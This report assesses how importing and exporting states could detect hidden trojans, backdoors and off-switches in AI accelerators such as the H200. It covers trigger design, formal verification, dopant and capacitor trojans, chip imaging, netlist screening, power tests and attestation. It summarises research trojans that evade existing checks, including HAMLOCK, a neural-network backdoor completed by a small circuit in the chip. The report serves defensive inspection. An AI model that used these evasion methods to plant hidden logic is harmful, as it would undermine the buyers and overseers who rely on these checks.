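A tester who has the circuit design can focus on signals that rarely change, since a trojan's designer would want to build the trigger from those. This narrows the search, but the tester still doesn't know which rare signals the trigger combines. In an example from *DETERRENT* (2022), a tester needs up to 20 million input patterns to be sure of activating the trigger. Larger circuits can require far more. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose eight signals out of 1,000, although one well-chosen pattern can cover many combinations at once.

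### Triggers that depend on a sequence

A trigger can also require several events in the right order. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes an encryption circuit that starts to leak its key after receiving four specific inputs in a set order.

Sequences are harder to find because the chip gives no sign of partial success. For a sequence of four 64-bit numbers, the tester has to get all four right together, and there are (2⁶⁴)⁴ = 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. If the chip reacted visibly to each correct number, the tester could find them one at a time, in at most four times 585 years.

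*TroPUF* (2026) describes triggers that count ordinary events and activate at a threshold, so they need no special input. A 56-bit counter that counts a billion events a second takes about 2.3 years to run through its full range, by which time the chip has passed its acceptance tests. A counter made of ordinary circuits loses its count when the power goes off, so operators could keep the count far below its maximum by restarting the machines every week. This defence fails if the chip can also store the count permanently.

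### What formal verification proves

Someone with the complete design can use formal verification instead of testing individual inputs. This means proving mathematically that the design has a stated property. The software treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would break the property. The 64-bit trigger number is built into the circuit, so the software can work backwards to it without trying 2⁶⁴ values.

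A successful proof covers every behaviour that the model of the design allows. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this exhaustiveness as the method's main strength, but says the method is seldom enough for a whole chip. The number of possible internal states explodes as the design grows, and engineers struggle to model the software around it.

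Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026) give an idea of what is feasible in *SecIC3*, where they tried to prove that a circuit's timing doesn't reveal the secret data it is processing. Their software compares two copies of the circuit that differ only in the secret. With a limit of one hour per attempt, it succeeded for eight of ten designs, including a small processor for which the proof took about two seconds. It failed on a floating-point divider and multiplier. For the multiplier, which has about 18,000 gates counting both copies, the best result covered only the first 15 clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that is less than a hundred-millionth of a second. An AI accelerator contains many thousands of multipliers.

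Such a proof would miss a trojan that waits for the sixteenth cycle. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) calls the limited number of cycles a fundamental weakness of this kind of checking. That seems too pessimistic, because the eight successful proofs by Tan and colleagues hold for any number of cycles.

Duque Antón and colleagues report even more encouraging results. They also compare two copies of a circuit, but give both the same inputs and let their histories differ. In many accelerators, a calculation's result depends only on the current inputs, so the history should make no difference. If one copy's history has triggered a trojan and the other's has not, the copies diverge and the software reports where. The method found all 28 trojans in a standard collection, including the one with the four-input sequence, and each proof took one to three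 seconds. It needs neither a trusted copy of the chip nor a list of known trojans.

The method needs the design code, and it does not cover triggers without memory. If a circuit misbehaves on one 64-bit input regardless of what came before, both copies misbehave in the same way. Other methods exist for those triggers. The larger restriction is that the method only works on circuits that carry nothing over from one calculation to the next, and the researchers leave processors to future work. A matrix multiplication unit in an H200 might well qualify, but the scheduler and the management circuits, where a remote off-switch is more likely, almost certainly would not.

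### The properties someone has to write down

A solver cannot directly check that a chip "does nothing undeclared". Engineers have to break this down into precise statements, for example that an ordinary program can never write to protected memory. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) says that "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves". If engineers forget a statement, the proof doesn't cover it, and they may forget one because nobody declared the functions they are trying to rule out.

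Engineers can test a list of properties by altering the design on purpose and checking whether a proof fails. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends this for weeding out properties that are true but useless. This test works only for the kinds of alteration the engineers thought of.

A complete specification would be better than a list. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves that a processor with several cores never does anything its instruction set forbids, whatever program it runs and for however long. This is close to what an importing state wants. But the proof leaves out the caches, and the design lacks several features of fast commercial processors. The model also leaves out power consumption, so the proof would miss a circuit that leaked data that way. Such a proof for the H200 would need a complete specification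 of its hardware, which Nvidia hasn't published.

AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. AI agents wrote most of Lee and Kang's proofs. Hickey directed a small group of agents that took five weeks to turn a specification for a simple processor into a design ready for manufacture. Conventional software checks every proof, so neither result requires anyone to trust the AI. Formal verification may therefore soon be practical even for a chip as large as the H200. But it would still require the missing specification, and Nvidia would still have to hand over the design.

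Even when a chip's design is open, testing one part may show little about the whole. Nvidia has published the code of a small accelerator called NVDLA. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI to plan tests of the module that receives NVDLA's configuration commands. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Whether this is a security hole depends on what surrounds the module in a finished product, and the researchers make no claim about that.

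### From the design file to the silicon

A proof about a design file applies to a chip only if the chip matches the file. HaTCh, a method for detecting trojans, has mathematical guarantees, but *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (2018) points out that they cover only trojans already in the design, not ones that a factory adds.

The mismatch can begin before manufacturing. Design software assembles a chip's circuit from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that often come from the foundry. Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, hid trojans inside such cells. The list of cells and connections stayed the same, and every detection method they tried on that list failed, including 100,000 random tests, machine learning and a formal comparison with the clean design. In an encryption circuit of about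 160,000 gates, 20 altered cells added 0.05 per cent to the area.

The formal comparison failed because it compared two identical lists. A buyer could instead look inside the cells. A library has far fewer types of cell than a chip has cells, so checking each type against a trusted version seems manageable, at least for someone the foundry allows to see them.

### A trojan made of dopants

Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other elements that change how silicon conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) proposes a trojan that changes only the dopants in a few transistors. The paper's simplest example is an inverter, a gate that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Swapping the type of dopant in the right places connects the output permanently to the supply voltage and cuts it off from ground. The gate then always produces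 a 1, but its wiring and the outlines of its transistors look the same as before.

"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" describes a trojan in a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts one unpredictable 128-bit number, using another as the key. The trojan fixes the whole key and all but 32 bits of the other number. Anyone who knows the fixed bits has to try only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possibilities, instead of 2¹²⁸, to guess an output.

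This trojan has no trigger, so it is active during every test, but the encryption scrambles the output well enough to pass a standard set of statistical tests for randomness. The generator's self-test compares a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. In an extended version of the paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) explain that the attacker can simulate different fixed values until one gives the right checksum, which takes about two billion attempts on average. Their trojan alters four transistors in each storage element, only about 900 in total.

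Becker and colleagues simulated the trojan but didn't manufacture it. They expected optical inspection to miss it, because inspectors usually photograph the wiring and the transistor outlines. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) soon showed, using a chip built on the same principle, that an electron microscope can tell the dopants apart. Finding the trojan this way is therefore possible but takes much more work, because the inspector has to expose a deeper layer and take up to 16 times as many images as for a layer of wiring.

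### A trojan made of a capacitor

In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues manufactured a small open-source processor containing their trojan. They assumed an attacker at the foundry who receives a finished and correct layout. The attacker can alter existing circuits or add new ones in the empty spaces, but can't enlarge the chip or move its components.

The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Whenever a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor, and between switches the charge leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch this wire. A program written to trigger the trojan switches it rapidly, and after about 7 to 14 switches the capacitor holds enough charge to activate the trojan. The trojan then changes the bit that records whether the running program has full control of the processor.

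The attack worked on all ten chips the researchers tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. The trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. Verifying the design code would not have revealed it, because the attacker adds it afterwards and the code describes only zeros and ones, not the charge on a capacitor. In simulation, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The researchers' readings of the whole processor's power varied by up to three microwatts in either direction, which would hide the trigger's power use.

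A2 adds a gate and some wires, which someone could find by comparing images of the chip with the layout. The dopant trojan adds neither, but it can only alter existing circuits. Yang and colleagues note that this makes an elaborate trigger hard to build, and a trojan with a simple trigger or none is easier to find by testing. Hiding a trojan from one kind of check often makes it easier to find with another, so combining different checks is more useful than repeating one.

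### Physical limits on hidden capacity

Large amounts of hidden computing power are easier to rule out, because computing takes up silicon, moves data and uses energy. An inspector can measure all three without relying on the chip's own reports.

For silicon, the limit is

TPP ≤ die area × highest achievable performance density.

The regulators' preference for counting transistors rests on much the same idea. With a die of about 800 square millimetres, the H200 has a performance density of 19.8. If a cautious inspector assumes that a better design on the same manufacturing process could double that, the die could have a TPP of up to about 31,700, above the ceiling of 21,000. Area alone can therefore rule out a chip ten times as powerful as declared, but not one that is 30 per cent more powerful. The inspector can set a much tighter limit by photographing the die and counting its processing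 units. An H200 die has 144 units, of which 132 are declared, so at the same speed it could be only about 9 per cent more powerful than declared.

Memory bandwidth limits some kinds of work and hardly affects others. The relation is

operations per second ≤ bandwidth × operations per byte fetched.

An H200 fetches up to 4.8 trillion bytes a second, so it must perform about 412 operations per byte to reach its peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second. When a language model writes text for one user, the chip fetches each 8-bit parameter and uses it for only two operations, one multiplication and one addition. This limits the chip to 9.6 trillion operations a second, about half a per cent of its peak, so hidden arithmetic units would not help. When the chip multiplies two large matrices, however, it can reuse each number thousands of times. For 8-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and columns and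 ideal reuse, the bandwidth would support about 13 times the H200's peak. Bandwidth therefore limits serving a few users at a time much more effectively than it limits training.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip draws turns into heat, so a power meter or a measurement of the cooling system gives a third limit:

operations per second ≤ power ÷ energy per operation.

Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, or about 0.35 picojoules per 8-bit operation at full speed. If hidden units doubled the chip's speed at the same efficiency, it would draw about 1,400 watts, which its power supply and cooling could not sustain. But units running at a lower voltage use less energy per operation, and if a designer could halve that energy, the chip could run at double speed, a TPP of about 31,700, on 700 watts. A chip that ran below full speed during the laboratory test would also draw less power there.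 To detect a later increase in speed, the exporting state would need power readings from the buyer's data centre.

These limits are loose by a factor of perhaps two, but they are tight enough to rule out a secret supercomputer. They cannot rule out a small control circuit. A circuit that recognises a 64-bit number might need 1,000 transistors, while the H200 has about 80 billion. According to Becker and colleagues, comparing a chip's power consumption or timing with a trusted sample typically detects only trojans that make up at least a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. In an H200, that is at least 8 million transistors. The A2 trigger draws half a microwatt, less than a billionth of the H200's 700 watts.

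Rulers, cameras and power meters can therefore help an exporting state that is worried about undeclared performance, but they are almost no help to an importing state that is worried about a hidden off-switch.

### How many chips to test

Someone might also tamper with only some of the chips in a shipment. If 1 per cent are altered, a random sample of about 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). As a rule of thumb, the sample needed for that chance is three divided by the altered share, so about 3,000 chips if one in a thousand is altered. If only one chip in a shipment of 10,000 is altered, the inspector has to examine 9,500 for the same chance of including it.

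A sample that includes an altered chip reveals the alteration only if the examination recognises it. If the examination recognises an altered chip only half the time, the chance of success with 300 chips falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent, and getting back to 95 per cent takes about 600 chips. If the examination can't detect the alteration at all, testing more chips doesn't help.

A function in the master design is in every chip, so any chip the inspector picks will contain it. Likewise, a trojan that a foundry adds to its masks, as in the dopant attack, is in every chip made with those masks. If a test misses the function or trojan in one of these chips, repeating the test on another 299 will miss it too. It makes more sense to compare many chips quickly, to check that they are all alike, and to spend most of the money on examining one or two as thoroughly as possible, even if that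 destroys them.

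## Experiments in finding hidden circuits

The most thorough way to look for an extra circuit is to take a chip apart and compare it with the layout file that the factory worked from. This destroys the chip and requires the designer to share the file. Inspectors can also screen a design file for suspicious structures without having a chip, or measure how a working chip behaves without having the file. Researchers have tested all three methods, mostly on chips far smaller than an H200.

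### Comparing a chip with its layout file

A chip's transistors lie under many layers of wiring. Delayering means polishing or etching away one layer at a time and photographing each surface, using a scanning electron microscope. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and can show details a few nanometres wide. The electrons don't travel far into the material, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, so the laboratory has to remove each layer to see the next one, which destroys the chip.

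In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tried the shortcut of photographing only the lowest layer of four real chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. This layer contains the standard cells that make up the logic. The researchers reached it by milling and etching away the silicon from the back of each chip.

The researchers split into a red team, which created differences between the chips and their layout files, and a blue team, which tried to find them. The chips already existed, so the red team altered the files, as All About Circuits explains. For the blue team, this was much the same as if someone at the factory had altered the chips. Each chip differed from its file at ten random positions. In four of them, the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, a cell without logic that occupies a gap. In the other six, the chip had a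 different logic cell from the one in the file. The red team changed 40 of about 3.4 million cells in total, and the blue team didn't know which.

The blue team's software stitched the photographs together, corrected the distortions and aligned the result with the layout file so that it could cut out and label a picture of every cell. Where the file showed filler, the software then checked for vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots in the pictures and that filler cells lack. It compared every other cell with a reference picture for its label and flagged poor matches.

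| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (square millimetres) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Changes missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
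| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Software running time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them caused by dust or debris on the samples. On the 28-nanometre chip, the software flagged 367 cells, of which seven were real changes. An analyst who spent a minute on each flagged cell would need about six hours, which is very little time for a search through 1.5 million cells.

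This is a strong result because the chips were real, the changes were tiny, and imaging each chip took between one and just over two days. But the photographs don't cover the wiring in the upper layers, so a change made only there would go unnoticed. Puschner and colleagues also assume that the original layout is free of backdoors. If the designer had put a hidden function into the layout file, it would be in the chip too, and the comparison would show no difference. An inspector who found no differences could say that the cells in one chip, which no longer works, match the layout file as far as cells can be told apart in the photographs.

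### Cells that look alike

The red team chose its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same photographs to count such cells. For each type of cell, they combined 50 examples into a clean map of its vias, then compared the maps of all cells with the same width but different functions.

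Most cells were easy to distinguish. The exceptions were mainly pairs of opposites, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the 1 on unchanged. The 28-nanometre library had five pairs with identical via patterns. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though some of its pairs had nearly identical patterns.

Dorschel and colleagues used via maps instead of reference pictures and found all 24 of the red team's replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nanometres and from 343 to 91 at 28 nanometres, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nanometres. At 65 nanometres, they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright blemishes in the photographs for vias. Using both methods together would probably be better than using either alone.

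The researchers then designed a trojan that exploits the lookalikes. In the layout of a small open-source processor, they swapped two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, so that the processor treated every program as having full privileges. The new cells fitted the existing wiring, so nothing else had to change. The researchers didn't manufacture the processor. But at 28 nanometres the swapped cells have the same via patterns as the originals, so the chip would match the layout file in a comparison.

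This trojan would be easy to find by other means. It has no trigger, so any test program that tried to read protected memory would succeed when it should fail. Dorschel and colleagues note that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. The dopant trojan involved a similar trade-off.

Designers can defend against this before a chip is made by setting their design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. In the test processor, this increased the area by only 0.013 per cent and the power consumption by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the chip. For a chip already on sale, an inspector could at least list the lookalike pairs and exclude them from any claim that the chip matches its file.

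Dorschel and colleagues expect newer processes to have more lookalikes. That is plausible because layouts are becoming more regular. But the researchers studied only four libraries, and the trend depends heavily on the 28-nanometre one. The H200 is made on a process several generations newer than that.

### X-ray imaging

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can show its wiring and transistors in three dimensions without delayering. No X-ray lens can focus on details this small, so researchers use a method called ptychography. They move the sample through the beam in tiny steps, so that the illuminated spots overlap, and record the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. A computer then works out what structure would have produced all the patterns. The sharpest images require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays.

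Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues set the record resolution of 4 nanometres in *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024). They imaged part of a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process and could make out individual transistors. The sample was less than 5 micrometres across, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair, and collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

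A related technique, laminography, tilts the sample so that X-rays can scan a flat chip without a small piece having to be cut out. The Paul Scherrer Institute demonstrated it on a 16-nanometre chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Laboratories without a synchrotron can build smaller instruments. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026) fitted a fast X-ray camera to a modified electron microscope and imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours. The same region had taken about 240 hours with their previous detector, and they estimate that a similar image would now take two hours.

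| Method | Chip | Resolution | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron, cut-out sample | 7 nm | 4 nm | under 5 micrometres across | 40 hours |
| Synchrotron, laminography, overview | 16 nm | 500 nm | 300 × 300 micrometres | 30 hours |
| Synchrotron, laminography, close-up | 16 nm | 18.9 nm | 40 micrometres across | 60 hours |
| Laboratory instrument | 130 nm | 75–80 nm | about 1,200 cubic micrometres | just over 10 hours |

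These methods are only partly non-destructive, although people often describe them that way. Aidukas and colleagues cut their sample out of the chip with an ion beam. According to HEXUS, a technician has to polish the chip to a thickness of 20 micrometres for laminography. Fonseca and colleagues thinned their chip to about 12 micrometres and coated it with platinum. *BeST* (November 2026) described synchrotron images of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, and that chip too needed thinning from the back. An H200 prepared in any of these ways would be very unlikely to work in a server again.

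X-rays have an advantage over photographs of the lowest layer because they also show the wiring. An inspector with the layout file could confirm that the metal and transistor shapes in the scanned region match the design, down to the resolution of the image. The image probably wouldn't reveal a change in dopants, which make up a minute fraction of the silicon. It also wouldn't show the rest of the die, and the sharpest images leave out almost all of it.

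### How long an AI accelerator would take

The blue team's 28-nanometre chip had an area of just under one square millimetre, and photographing it took 36 hours, or about 37 hours per square millimetre. An H200 die has an area of about 800 square millimetres. At the same rate, one microscope would need

800 × 37.4 ≈ 30,000 hours,

or about three and a half years. But the H200's features are much smaller. If the inspector needs pixels half as wide, each square millimetre contains four times as many of them, and the total rises to about 120,000 hours, or nearly 14 years. A hundred microscopes could finish in 50 days.

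A government could afford to photograph one die completely, which is enough to check for a change to the factory's masks. At an assumed $200 per hour of microscope time, the 120,000 hours would cost $24 million. Hsu's order from Lenovo works out at about $23,000 per chip, so an allowance of 100,000 H200s might be worth $2.3 billion, and the photography would add about 1 per cent.

The estimate covers only the lowest layer of one die. Photographing the wiring too would multiply the work, perhaps by ten, although the upper layers would go faster because their features are coarser. An accelerator that combines two large dies in a package, as Nvidia's newer designs do, would take twice as long. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory also has a logic die at its base where someone could hide a circuit. That die's layout belongs to the memory maker or its suppliers, not to Nvidia.

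False alarms would grow with the number of cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, the blue team got about one false alarm per 4,000 cells. If the H200's 80 billion transistors form cells of ten transistors each, the same rate would produce about 2 million false alarms. At ten seconds each, an analyst would need more than 5,500 hours, or about three working years, to review them. Software could do much of this review. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers in the red-team study, suggested that machine learning could probably improve detection enough to catch the changes the researchers had missed. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the microscopes are likely to be a bigger bottleneck than the analysts.

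An inspector could also photograph only the circuits that control start-up, firmware and remote management. These might cover 1 per cent of the die, or 8 square millimetres, which one microscope could photograph in about 50 days. The designer would have to point them out, and an attacker who expected this would put the trojan somewhere else. The inspector could also compare repeated parts of the die with each other. An H200 has 144 processing units that should be nearly identical, so comparing them would reveal a change to one of them even without the layout file, but not the same change made to all 144.

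X-ray imaging is much slower. Aidukas and colleagues recorded 14,000 resolution elements a second, each a cube about 4 nanometres wide, or roughly 0.0009 cubic micrometres a second. If the H200's circuitry is 5 micrometres deep, scanning its 4 billion cubic micrometres would take about 140,000 years. Physics Today reports that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut the 40-hour scan to one hour, which would reduce the time for the H200 to about 3,500 years.

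In *The Naked Chip* (2022), Levi and Aeppli, who helped develop the ptychographic version of laminography, wrote that mapping a processor's wiring took more than a day and that they expected to be able to map whole chips in hours within a few years. That still looks far away for a die as large as an H200's at a resolution of 19 nanometres. Scanning one at the rate of the close-up in the table would take more than 4,000 years. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a few suspicious spots than to searching a whole die.

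### Screening the design file

An importing state may fear the designer more than the factory. Comparing the chip with its layout file then helps little, and the inspector has to look for something suspicious in the file itself. Screening tools usually work from a netlist, a list of a circuit's gates and the connections between them. The tools treat the netlist as a graph, with gates as points and wires as lines, and look for parts that don't resemble the rest.

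A trojan's trigger often looks odd because it has to connect a signal that almost never changes to circuits that are busy all the time. Simple rules can find such signals, but they also flag many harmless circuits. Signals also rarely change in circuits that switch off idle parts of a chip to save power, or that exist only for factory tests. Machine learning can pick up subtler patterns, but most earlier tools needed labelled examples of trojans to learn from.

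The software in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) does not need examples. It first rewrites the whole circuit using only two-input AND gates and markers for inverted signals. Circuits that do the same job in the same way then look the same, and the software merges the duplicates. Next, it learns which kinds of connection are common in that design and scores each connection on how well it fits. It puts gates with unusual connections at the top of a list for a human to check.

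The main advance is scale. Popryho and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of trojans and eleven industrial-style designs, the largest with 9.87 million nodes. They report a clear separation between trojan gates and normal ones on large designs, and theirs was the only method in their comparison that worked reliably on every design with millions of nodes. They believe it is the first demonstration at this size. An AND gate takes about six transistors, so 9.87 million nodes correspond to about 60 million transistors, less than a thousandth of the number in an H200. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to circuit size, and an H200 consists largely of repeated units that an inspector would need to screen only once. Screening a full-size accelerator therefore seems feasible if the designer hands over the netlist.

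It is harder to say whether the method would find a new trojan. Public collections contain few trojans, most of them small, and researchers have used them for years. A tool trained on these examples may learn the habits of the people who made them. Popryho and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their software learns only from the design it is checking. But they still assume that a trojan's trigger has rare connections. They accept that a trojan could in theory imitate its surroundings perfectly, but consider this prohibitive in practice in a dense design.

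Attackers have sometimes gotten past assumptions like this. Dorschel and colleagues looked for cells that an existing check would confuse, and found them. Saravanan and colleagues hid trojans inside standard cells, where no tool that reads only the netlist could find them. The fairest test would give a team the screening software and ask them to build a trojan that it misses. Nobody seems to have published such a test for an AI accelerator design.

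Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found no comprehensive, standardised platform for checking the security of AI accelerators. They say that many existing defences each address a single known attack, and that a new attack can easily bypass them. Hasan and colleagues list reliable ground truth as an unsolved problem, meaning designs whose flaws researchers know for certain.

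Even a good tool produces mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose an inspector screens 10,000 circuit blocks, of which 10 contain a trojan. The tool catches 95 per cent of trojans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean blocks. It will flag

- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 blocks with a trojan, on average,
- 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 clean blocks.

Fewer than one in 20 of the flagged blocks has a trojan. The chance that an unflagged block contains one falls from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 20,000. But this depends on the tool catching 95 per cent of trojans. If it catches 95 per cent of those in public collections and only 20 per cent of new ones, the chance is about 1 in 1,200, hardly lower than before the test.

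A ranking like the one from Popryho and colleagues always puts some gates at the top, even in a circuit with no trojan, so the inspector has to decide how far down the list to go. For the largest test design, the top 1 per cent is 98,700 nodes. If the inspector checked them all and found innocent explanations, any remaining trojan would have to look ordinary or be absent from the netlist. The check would still not show that the factory had built what the netlist describes.

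### Power signatures

A buyer who has neither the design file nor permission to destroy a chip can still measure its power consumption from outside. Each transistor draws a little current when it switches, so the chip's power consumption varies with what it is doing. If the pattern differs from that of several known-good chips running the same program, something inside the chip may be different too. Sensors inside the chip could take similar measurements, but, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out, a factory that adds a trojan can also alter the circuit meant to detect it.

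*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, January 2026) tests a way to detect tampering from the power consumption of microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors in cars, appliances and industrial equipment. The researchers recorded a chip's power consumption with the ChipWhisperer-Lite, an inexpensive measuring board, while the chip ran a standard program. They trained two neural networks on recordings of untampered operation, one to produce convincing fake recordings and the other to tell the fakes from real ones. They kept the second network as a detector that flags any recording unlike the normal ones, and tested it on several kinds of tampering.

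This power test needs no examples of trojans and leaves the chip intact. Thummala and colleagues present it as a proof of concept for a middle level of screening. Ordinary acceptance tests are fast but reveal little, while X-rays and delayering take days to weeks per chip. Inspectors could run a power test on every chip in a delivery and use the results to choose a few for closer examination. The test also seems well suited to finding altered firmware, because different code produces a different power pattern even if the chip's outputs stay the same.

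An H200 would be much harder to screen than a microcontroller. A microcontroller does roughly one thing at a time, so a few extra operations can visibly change its power consumption, whereas an H200 runs thousands of arithmetic units at once. Even a 1 per cent difference in power consumption between genuine H200s would easily hide a small trojan, because 1 per cent of 700 watts is 7 watts, as much as 800 million average transistors draw.

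Genuine H200s can also differ from one another for innocent reasons. Their 12 disabled processing units may not be the same ones in every chip. The chip changes its speed and voltage as it warms up, and every legitimate firmware update may change the pattern again. Averaging many recordings or testing one part of the chip at a time would help, but no published test seems to show how well this would work on a data-centre accelerator.

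If the chips used as the known-good reference contain a trojan from the master design, the detector will learn the trojan's power consumption as part of the normal pattern. Someone therefore has to verify the reference chips, for example by delayering a few from the same batch. A clean power test then shows that a chip behaved like the reference chips while running this program. For a delivery of thousands, that is useful evidence that nobody swapped or modified individual chips in transit.

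### Hidden logic that passed existing checks

In two recent experiments, researchers took the attacker's role and tested whether the checks AI developers already use would detect a hidden circuit. Both experiments involved specialised accelerators for small image-recognition networks.

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) targeted FINN, an open-source tool that converts a trained neural network into an accelerator circuit for an FPGA. It assumed an attacker who can tamper with the tool, such as a dishonest employee on its development team. The altered tool left the neural network unchanged but added a small circuit near the end of the accelerator. This circuit counted the images and began falsifying results at the fifth. In the most severe version, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93 to 10 per cent, no better than guessing, and accuracy on a standard set of small photographs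 fell from 84 to 10 per cent.

FINN checks that its circuit agrees with the original network, and this check found nothing wrong. It uses a single image and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reached five. From this check, the inspector could conclude only that the circuit gave the right answer to one image after a reset.

The trojan escaped detection mainly because the check was weak. Testing five images in a row would have revealed it, although Ahmed and colleagues note that an attacker could choose a much higher number. The extra logic increased the use of one type of circuit element by up to 6.7 per cent. Anyone with a clean build for comparison would notice the increase, but a customer whose only copy of the tool is the altered one has none. Power consumption would have been a poor guide because it stayed within 9 milliwatts of the normal 1.6 to 2.1 watts.

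In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the neural network and the chip. They slightly changed at most three of the network's neurons to make them respond strongly to a secret mark in an image, such as a small coloured square. The network still classifies the image correctly, but a small circuit in the chip detects the strong response and changes the answer.

The altered network looks harmless to someone who examines it without the altered chip. According to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, the simplest version of the backdoor misclassified every marked image when the altered network ran on the altered chip. Without that chip, it misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them. Two standard tools for finding backdoors in neural networks detected nothing, and retraining the network did not remove the backdoor.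 A clean scan covers only the network, so the buyer would have to test the network again on the actual chip, and that test would help only if its images happened to include the secret mark.

Amgain and colleagues have weaker evidence for their claim that the circuit is also undetectable, because they ran no hardware tests and argued instead that such tests would be impractical. In their simulated chip designs, the circuit increased the area by at most about 0.1 per cent, and often by much less. But Help Net Security reports that it raised one design's power consumption by between about one and a few per cent, which a comparison with a trusted chip might well detect. The blue team's photographs could also reveal added cells if the inspector had a clean layout file.

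Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that an effective defence would combine checks of the finished silicon with monitoring of the neural network while it runs. He expects the attack to also work on language models that run on specialised accelerators. The study did not cover general-purpose chips such as the H200. Those would be harder to attack, because the buyer chooses the network after the chip leaves the factory, and software decides which of the chip's many units calculates each neuron.

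## Checking a chip's identity and location after export

Delayering and X-ray imaging require an inspector to have physical access to the chip. When an H200 is running in a data centre abroad, an official can still send it requests over a network, and the chip can sign its replies. The signature shows which chip replied, and the response time sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be.

### Device keys and attestation

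The factory gives each H200 a matching pair of keys, one secret and one public. The secret key is a long random number fixed in the chip's fuses, and the chip uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only a holder of the secret key can produce one. Nvidia issues a certificate for each chip that links the public key to that particular H200.

Attestation uses the key to report on the chip's identity and software. It works roughly like this:

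1. At start-up, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes.
2. A verifier, such as the owner, Nvidia or an auditor, sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the random number, the fingerprint and some of its settings.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, and makes sure that the report contains the random number it sent. Otherwise someone could send back an old report.
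5. The verifier compares the fingerprint with those of the firmware versions that Nvidia has released.

Attestation provides far better evidence than a serial number on a sticker. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case had real labels but no keys, so they could not have signed anything. Attestation can also help against undeclared capability. If a buyer altered a chip's firmware to turn disabled units back on, the fingerprint would change. Exploiting a flaw after start-up would not change the fingerprint, because the chip has already taken it by then.

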